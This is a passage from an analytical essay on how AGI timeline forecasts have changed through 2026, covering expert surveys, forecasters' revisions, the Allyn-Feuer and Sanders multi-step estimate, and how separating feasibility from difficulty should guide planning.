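Rewording the question can shift these dates more than years of research have. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asks the other half how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Both figures are shorter than the combined figure from 2022, so the wording does not explain the change between the two surveys.

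The analysts also have to combine each person's three answers into one forecast for the whole group. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report for AI Impacts (2024), Tom Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass exactly through the answers. This changed the overall result only slightly.

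Two other choices made more difference. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, which are both about machines that can do all human work. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. If three researchers give HLMI a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of arriving by some year, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

By his method, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it would be by 2103. The same survey's best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Either result would be accurate to report, but the two give very different impressions of what researchers expect.

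*ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on the survey, calls the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations senseless. But it describes 2047 as a reasonable if somewhat late date, and says researchers were probably reasoning more clearly about tasks than about occupations. If so, combining the two sets of answers makes the forecast worse.

Adamczewski also measured how much respondents disagreed. A quarter gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For automation by 2103, a quarter still gave a chance below 25%, while the most confident quarter gave about 100%. Some of those below 25% may think the problem is extremely hard and others that it is impossible, but the survey's questions do not distinguish these views.

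The trend between surveys is more reliable than any one date, because AI Impacts analysed the answers in much the same way each time. Adamczewski's choices would change the dates, but they give no reason to think the forecasts lengthened after 2022.

### The lengthening of 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely changed their minds more often. Many shortened their timelines in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but many lengthened them again in the second half of the year. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year, which increased the expected wait from six and a half years to nearly eight.

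Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives several reasons why forecasts lengthened. One is that the reasoning models' gains mostly did not carry over to less tidy work, as many people had hoped they would. Developers had trained the models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. The models got much better at logic, but they were not suddenly able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one route to very fast progress.

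The gains also looked hard to repeat. Analysts attributed more than two thirds of the improvement to giving models more time to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there were not enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred. Forecasters also gave more weight to the fact that improvements get harder to find. *AI 2027* had left this out of its first model, and adding it made the forecast dates one to two years later.

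These findings gave little reason to think that general AI was infeasible. Wiblin thought that even if it did not arrive by 2032, people would "almost certainly" develop it eventually. He was also unsure that the reasons to expect a delay were sound, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times and had always found something else to scale up.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast shows in more detail how this kind of learning works. In his post for Redwood Research after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, he gave his probabilities that AI would be able to do all AI research and development:

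| | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between then and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

Almost all of the change is in the first four years. If full automation has not arrived by the start of 2029, its chance of arriving in the following four years is 33% on the old figures and 35% on the new ones.

Greenblatt lengthened his forecast even though AI was improving faster than before. The time horizon measured by METR was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. But he had thought there was a good case for much faster progress that year, and it did not happen. To reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he thought was only about 25% likely. Even then, he expected the full automation of research engineering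 to take substantially more than another year.

He also treated the year's steady progress as evidence that AI was not about to level off shortly after GPT-4. He thus became more confident that progress would continue but less confident that it would soon produce general AI. Of all the changes of mind in this period, his comes closest to matching the claim. However, his increased confidence was in continued progress, and he did not give a separate probability that general AI is feasible.

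A reader asked whether Greenblatt was inferring too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That would explain why GPT-5 disappointed people, but not why progress had been slower all year than Greenblatt had thought plausible.

### The reversal of 2026

In October 2025, when confidence in AI agents was near its low point, Karpathy estimated that agents that could work like an employee were about a decade away. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of coding agents, which he had recently dismissed as "slop", but the remarks Wiblin quotes include no new date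 for agents that could work like an employee, so they do not show how far his forecast moved.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 changed opinion because many programmers found they could leave it to complete substantial projects alone. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. His best explanation was that with more data and computing power, models made fewer mistakes at each step, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. Forecasters who had lengthened their timelines because they thought a discovery was missing learned that agents could become useful without it, though perhaps not useful enough to count as general AI.

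Wiblin also came to think extra thinking time had contributed less than people believed in 2025, which weakened one of the main reasons forecasts had lengthened. The time horizon had been doubling about every four months since mid-2024, rather than every 170 days as Greenblatt had expected. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the Mythos model had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

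Wiblin was nonetheless cautious about the evidence. METR's comparison times come from people who have never seen the code before, and someone who worked on it every day might sometimes need only a tenth as long. A 50% success rate also obscures how unevenly AI performs. By METR's rule of thumb, when AI succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle third, so a company would still need people for tasks of that length.

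### The forecast of November 2026

METR's October report on Anthropic caused the largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

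That milestone concerns AI research rather than general AI. But the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would meet most definitions of general AI.

METR estimated that the overall pace of progress was 1.9 times the old one and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

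The group then made several forecasts with different methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
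| Keep only runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four extend a trend without allowing for AI to speed up research further, so they could be too late. But they draw heavily on data from one company, and the group chose them after seeing METR's report, so they are not independent evidence. Short trends can also mislead. For example, Wiblin calculated in July that if Anthropic's recent revenue growth continued, its revenue would equal the output of the world economy by early 2028.

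The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. Even if the guess of 80% is right, METR's range for the overall pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, puts AI's own contribution at a speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.6. When the group also required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecasts moved later, because a gradual rise fits slower growth than the model usually assumes.

Treating an estimate as a fact raises a more general problem. Someone who gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more should need strong evidence to change their mind. To raise that chance to 50%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The group could reply that it no longer trusts the model that produced the 4%. It looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion, and it acknowledged that it had published quickly and might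 have made errors.

Lifland and colleagues also want AI companies to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. But in 2025 they moved their dates later, even though this weakened their case, so wanting a pause is unlikely to entirely explain their forecasts.

### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Other researchers' forecasts were moving in the same direction, but less sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post online by June 2026, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He left the remaining 25% for later dates partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong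 about everything".

LEAP's experts were much further from the AI Futures group, with a conditional median of 2050 in spring 2026. They used a demanding definition. They also answered before METR's report, so they may have changed their minds since. Their short-term forecasts suggest they expected too little progress. The median expert thought the time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but according to Forecasting Research Institute data, it had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

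Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts predicted that score about five years too late, but their AGI forecasts are not necessarily wrong by the same amount, since they may think such problems are a small part of what AGI needs.

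The 103 researchers polled by Cybernews in October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. These groups total about 68 people. Since 54 respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 must have held that view while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. They apparently did not think that needing a breakthrough implied a long wait, or even that AGI had yet to arrive.

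### Which periods fit the claim?

For the claim to fit a period, confidence in feasibility must have risen while the expected date moved later.

| Period | Confidence in feasibility | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1980s, the founders | High from the start | Later |
| 1972 to 2006, polls | Unknown at first, low by 2006 | Later |
| 2006 to 2013, polls | Apparently higher | Earlier |
| 2016 to 2022, AI Impacts surveys | Not measured | Mixed |
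| 2022 to 2024, AI Impacts surveys | Not measured | Earlier |
| Second half of 2025, close followers of AI | High and steady | Later |
| 2026, close followers of AI | High | Earlier |

There is no period in which forecasters clearly became surer that general AI was feasible while also moving their dates later. AI's founders and the forecasters of 2025 did move their dates later, but they were already nearly certain it was feasible and could hardly become surer. Both shifts followed a burst of especially early predictions, so some of the change may have been a return to more ordinary views.

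The share of people who say "never" is the best available measure of doubt that general AI will arrive. It was 41% at Dartmouth in 2006. Among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 4% said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance, and in the Cybernews poll 3.9% said AGI could not be built. These groups answered different questions, so doubt probably fell less than the figures suggest. Even so, people seem to have become more confident since 2006 that general AI will arrive, and to expect it sooner.

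The averages could hide researchers who became more confident that HLMI will arrive but now expect it later, like some of those whom the 2019 survey contacted twice. AI Impacts could look for them by surveying the same people again and also asking how likely HLMI is ever to arrive.

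## What follows from treating feasibility and difficulty as independent?

Two estimates are independent if learning about one leaves the other unchanged. A forecaster who treats feasibility and difficulty as independent might read a convincing argument that the brain is a kind of computer, become surer that people can build general AI, and keep the same conditional median.

The formula for combining feasibility and difficulty holds whether or not they are independent, but people assume independence when they change one without reconsidering the other, or when they average each separately. The assumption is rarely quite true, if only because decades of failure to build general AI are evidence about both. Estimating them separately can still be useful.

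### Two mistakes it prevents

One mistake is to infer that general AI is near from the fact that it is possible. Herbert Simon's forecasts are an example. In 1960, three years after saying that machines could already think, he expected them to be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", as Shah and colleagues recount. The programs of the 1950s were good evidence that machines could do some reasoning, but poor evidence of how much work remained. Simon could not have got the figure of twenty years from those programs alone, though he may have had other reasons for it.

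The opposite mistake is to infer that something is impossible because it is far off. In 2016 a panel of 17 experts wrote a report for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. According to AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel found that no "general purpose" AI existed, that each application took years of specialised work, and that reliable robots were expensive. These are reasons to doubt that superhuman robots would arrive by 2030, but the overview gives no reason to think them impossible. Part of the evidence was also soon out of date, because within a few years single language models could translate, write code and answer exam questions.

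Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about nuclear energy in 1933. The known method, firing particles at atoms, produced energy very inefficiently, and he said anyone who hoped for power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Shah and colleagues note that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction days later.

### What the assumption costs

Treating the two factors as independent can cause an error when a forecaster combines several views. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to two views. On the optimistic view, general AI is 95% likely to be feasible, and the median time to its arrival if it is feasible is 15 years. On the pessimistic view, the figures are 50% and 60 years. As before, assume a constant hazard rate and that people will build general AI if they can.

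If general AI is feasible, its chance of arriving within 20 years is 60.3% on the optimistic view and 20.6% on the pessimistic one. Multiplying each figure by the probability of feasibility on that view gives 57.3% and 10.3%, which average 34%.

A forecaster who assumed independence might instead average the two factors separately. The average confidence in feasibility is 72.5% and the average conditional chance is 40.5%, which multiply to 29%. The difference is the covariance of the two factors, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

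average of (p × q) = (average p) × (average q) + covariance of p and q

Here p is a view's confidence that general AI is feasible, and q is its chance of arrival within 20 years if it is feasible. Each view's p and q differ from their averages in the same direction, by 22.5 and 19.8 percentage points respectively. The covariance is therefore 0.225 × 0.198, or about 4.5 percentage points.

| Chance of arrival | Keeping each view whole | Averaging the factors separately |
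|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | 17% |
| Within 20 years | 34% | 29% |
| Within 50 years | 54% | 49% |
| Within 100 years | 64% | 61% |
| Ever | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Unconditional median | 41 years | 54 years |

A gap of a few percentage points moves the median by 13 years, because the curves are rising slowly by the time they reach 50%.

Averaging separately gives the wrong answer because it weights both views equally in the conditional timeline. If general AI does arrive, the optimistic view is more likely to have been right, since the chance of arrival is 95% under that view and only 50% under the other. The optimistic view should therefore get 95/145, or about 66%, of the weight. This raises the conditional chance of arrival within 20 years from 40.5% to 46.6%, and multiplying that by the 72.5% average chance of arrival gives the correct 34%.

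The error can also go the other way. If the view that is 95% sure of feasibility has the 60-year median, and the 50% view has the 15-year one, the true average is 25%, but averaging the two factors separately still gives 29%. This matches the claim under test, that better-informed people are surer of feasibility and expect a longer wait. If that claim were true, averaging the two factors separately across experts and beginners would overestimate the chance of general AI in the near future.

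### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can also split the question into many more than two factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used ten. They were entering a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043. They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed:

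| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
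| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.4% |

The running-cost step lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and that existing hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years, and thought better software was unlikely to close the rest of the gap.

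Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called AGI possible and likely, and expected much higher chances after 2043, so their 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 does not reflect doubt about feasibility. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

They knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but they defend their method by saying that they did not treat the steps as independent. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are related. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

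### Christiano's objections

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the method required too many separate successes, when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better software can run on worse chips, and a very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve variables is above average by requiring each to be above average. If the variables are independent, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2.

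Sanders replied that the steps were conditional, but this does not fully answer the objection. Conditional probabilities are right for a fixed list of necessary steps, whereas Christiano argues that the requirements are not fixed, because how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is. Christiano conceded that he had been partly unfair about running costs, since that step already accounts for the tradeoff between better software and worse hardware.

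They also disagreed about war. Christiano said that a war makes AGI harder but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up delays instead of multiplying by the chance of avoiding them. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. He expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come close to the deadline. He agreed that if AGI were on track to come early, a war would be much less likely to delay it past 2043.

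This matters because it is hard to imagine a truly conditional probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the algorithms are equally likely to come early or late. If they come early, AI has a 60% chance of learning fast enough, and the project has a 70% chance of avoiding serious delays. If they come late, the chances are 20% and 10%. Each step has an average chance of 40%, so someone picturing a typical case would multiply the averages and get 16%. Multiplying within each case and then averaging the results gives 22%. If AI does learn fast enough, the algorithms are more likely to have come early, so the correct chance of avoiding delays is then 55%.

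Small errors also add up when they go in the same direction. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had overestimated the chance of failure at every step by a factor of two, the product would be 12% instead of 0.4%. Their errors may well go in the same direction, since most steps depend on how much AI speeds up research. Christiano and Sanders agreed that the size of this speedup was probably their main disagreement. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, one of the paper's authors said that they had assumed only forerunners of AGI, such as expensive human-level systems, when estimating how fast people could build factories and power plants. A commenter replied that these forerunners would already be speeding up research for many of the years before 2043.

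### The ten steps in late 2026

The algorithm step now looks more than 60% likely to succeed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and METR's report on Anthropic led his group to move its forecasts earlier again. An automated coder could help find the missing algorithms, though it would not complete the step. The learning step is less certain, since AI systems still do not learn on the job as people do.

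Two of the ten steps, running cost and chip production, depend on the same disputed estimate of the brain's computing power. Ajeya Cotra's figure for the lifetime anchor was 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times lower than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. If her figure is right and AI is about as efficient as the brain, the hardware of 2023 was already roughly cheap enough. AI would also need fewer new chips, which would make the production step much easier.

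Progress in language models is weaker evidence about robots. Sanders argued that robot bodies were themselves a bottleneck, because many people would operate robots remotely for low pay, but hardly any companies hired them to do it. A better AI would not remove that obstacle unless it could work with worse bodies than a human operator can, or design better ones.

Regulation may have become more likely. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, the philosopher said that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China were both possible. Some of the other risks have shrunk slightly because less time remains before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed one severe depression every 200 years, with a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. With 17 years left instead of 20, the chance of avoiding that delay rises from 95%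 to about 96%.

If a forecaster raised the probability of the algorithm step to 90% and that of the running-cost step to 80%, and kept the others the same, the combined probability would be 3%. But keeping the others the same would again be a mistake, because early success with algorithms would allow more time for training, building factories and recovering from a war, which should raise most of the later probabilities.

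The estimate also depends heavily on how general AI is defined. If it means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it would not need low running costs, robots or mass production. Without those three steps, the original probabilities multiply to 9%. This is only a rough guide, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the remaining probabilities with the stricter target in mind.

### What to ask, and what should change the answers

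Anyone who asks for a forecast should first define general AI and ask how likely it is ever to arrive. They should then ask separately for the dates by which, assuming it does arrive, it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have done so. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel versions of both questions, but because it set a cut-off of 2100, the answers combined doubts about feasibility with the possibility of a ban.

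The forecaster should therefore also say how likely a deliberate slowdown is, and how the dates would change if one happened. Suppose one forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Another forecaster might also say 41% because they expect research to progress more slowly but expect no deliberate slowdown. If governments then signed a treaty to limit AI development, the two should revise their forecasts differently, but the 41% alone would not show why.

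Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind because officials need to know what their decisions would change. Officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether a new policy would make it more or less likely.

Different news should move different answers:

| News | Confidence in feasibility | Conditional date without a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown |
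|---|---|---|---|
| A machine does something that sceptics said no machine could do | Higher | Earlier, if this suggests that little work remains | Perhaps higher |
| Chip factories or power plants fall behind schedule | Unchanged | Later | Unchanged |
| AI makes AI research much faster | Little change | Earlier | Perhaps higher |
| Models miss an expected milestone | Little change | Later | Perhaps lower |
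| Governments agree on a treaty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |

A missed milestone is mostly evidence about the speed of progress, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research could lengthen his forecast in 2025 without doubting that AGI was feasible. Lifland and colleagues are likewise judging speed, not feasibility, when they estimate that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario reaches in three years would take 3.3 to 4.3 years.

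The same news can also affect two forecasters differently. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ crucially in how far they trust benchmark scores as a measure of progress towards human-level AI. A record score should therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's. Before seeing a result, forecasters could write down which of their answers it would change, so that they cannot dismiss it afterwards as irrelevant.

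Readers also need to distinguish a forecaster's answer about feasibility from the answer about difficulty. AI Futures Project repeats in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that AGI will eventually be built and might be built soon, but that its forecasters cannot confidently predict a year. Some newspapers had reported that one of them predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. He had changed his date, but the group was still as confident as before that AGI would arrive.

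### Planning for ten years and for a hundred

A school system planning courses for the next ten years and an agency designing a nuclear waste store for the next century should react differently to the same news. Suppose both start with a 70% chance that general AI is feasible and a median arrival time of 25 years if it is. As before, the numbers are invented, and we assume that the hazard rate is constant and that people build general AI if they can.

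| | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16.9% | 65.6% |
| Feasibility rises to 90% | 21.8% | 84.4% |
| Conditional median doubles to 50 years | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Both changes | 11.7% | 67.5% |

Doubling the wait cuts the ten-year chance almost in half but the hundred-year chance by only a fifth. Greater confidence in feasibility raises both chances by the same proportion, which adds 5 percentage points to the ten-year chance and 19 to the hundred-year chance. If the planners learn both that the wait is twice as long and that general AI is more likely to be feasible, the school system has less reason to expect it within its planning period, while the agency's forecast barely changes. The school system should therefore pay most attention to news about difficulty, and the agency should pay most attention to news about feasibility.

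A single date is a poor guide for most people because they have plans of several lengths. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it arrives 3 to 100 years from March 2026, when he wrote. He warns officials not to pick whichever date in such a range suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not act as if it won't, even though an eruption is unlikely.

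Ord recommends that governments and academics prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. But he does not think everyone should drop slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. He suspects that people who already work on AI risks may focus too much on early dates.

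Google DeepMind's safety plan shows how uncertainty can justify preparing early. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that it will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that developers can quickly add to current systems. They leave out more fundamental research that might take many years, although they acknowledge that it could improve safety more.

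This plan depends only on a chance of early arrival that is too large to ignore, not on the median or on certainty about feasibility. But that chance alone does not determine how to divide the money. Suppose a quick measure would prevent 40% of the harm whenever general AI arrived, while a slower one would prevent 80%, but only if general AI took more than ten years. If someone could fund only one, the slower measure would be better unless arrival within ten years was more than 50% likely. But if everyone chose the slower measure, there would be no protection if general AI arrived within ten years. DeepMind's choice therefore makes more sense for one developer than for the whole field.

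The plan also depends on the current approach to general AI. If progress with that approach slows drastically, Shah and colleagues expect that much of their work would matter less, but that the danger would also be smaller. If a different approach replaces it, they would have to rethink the plan.

Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They recommend spending first on things that are useful whenever general AI arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems. Other policies can wait for particular signs. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before its release, while help for workers can respond to job losses. But retraining and unemployment schemes take years to set up,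 so governments would have to start before the losses appear.
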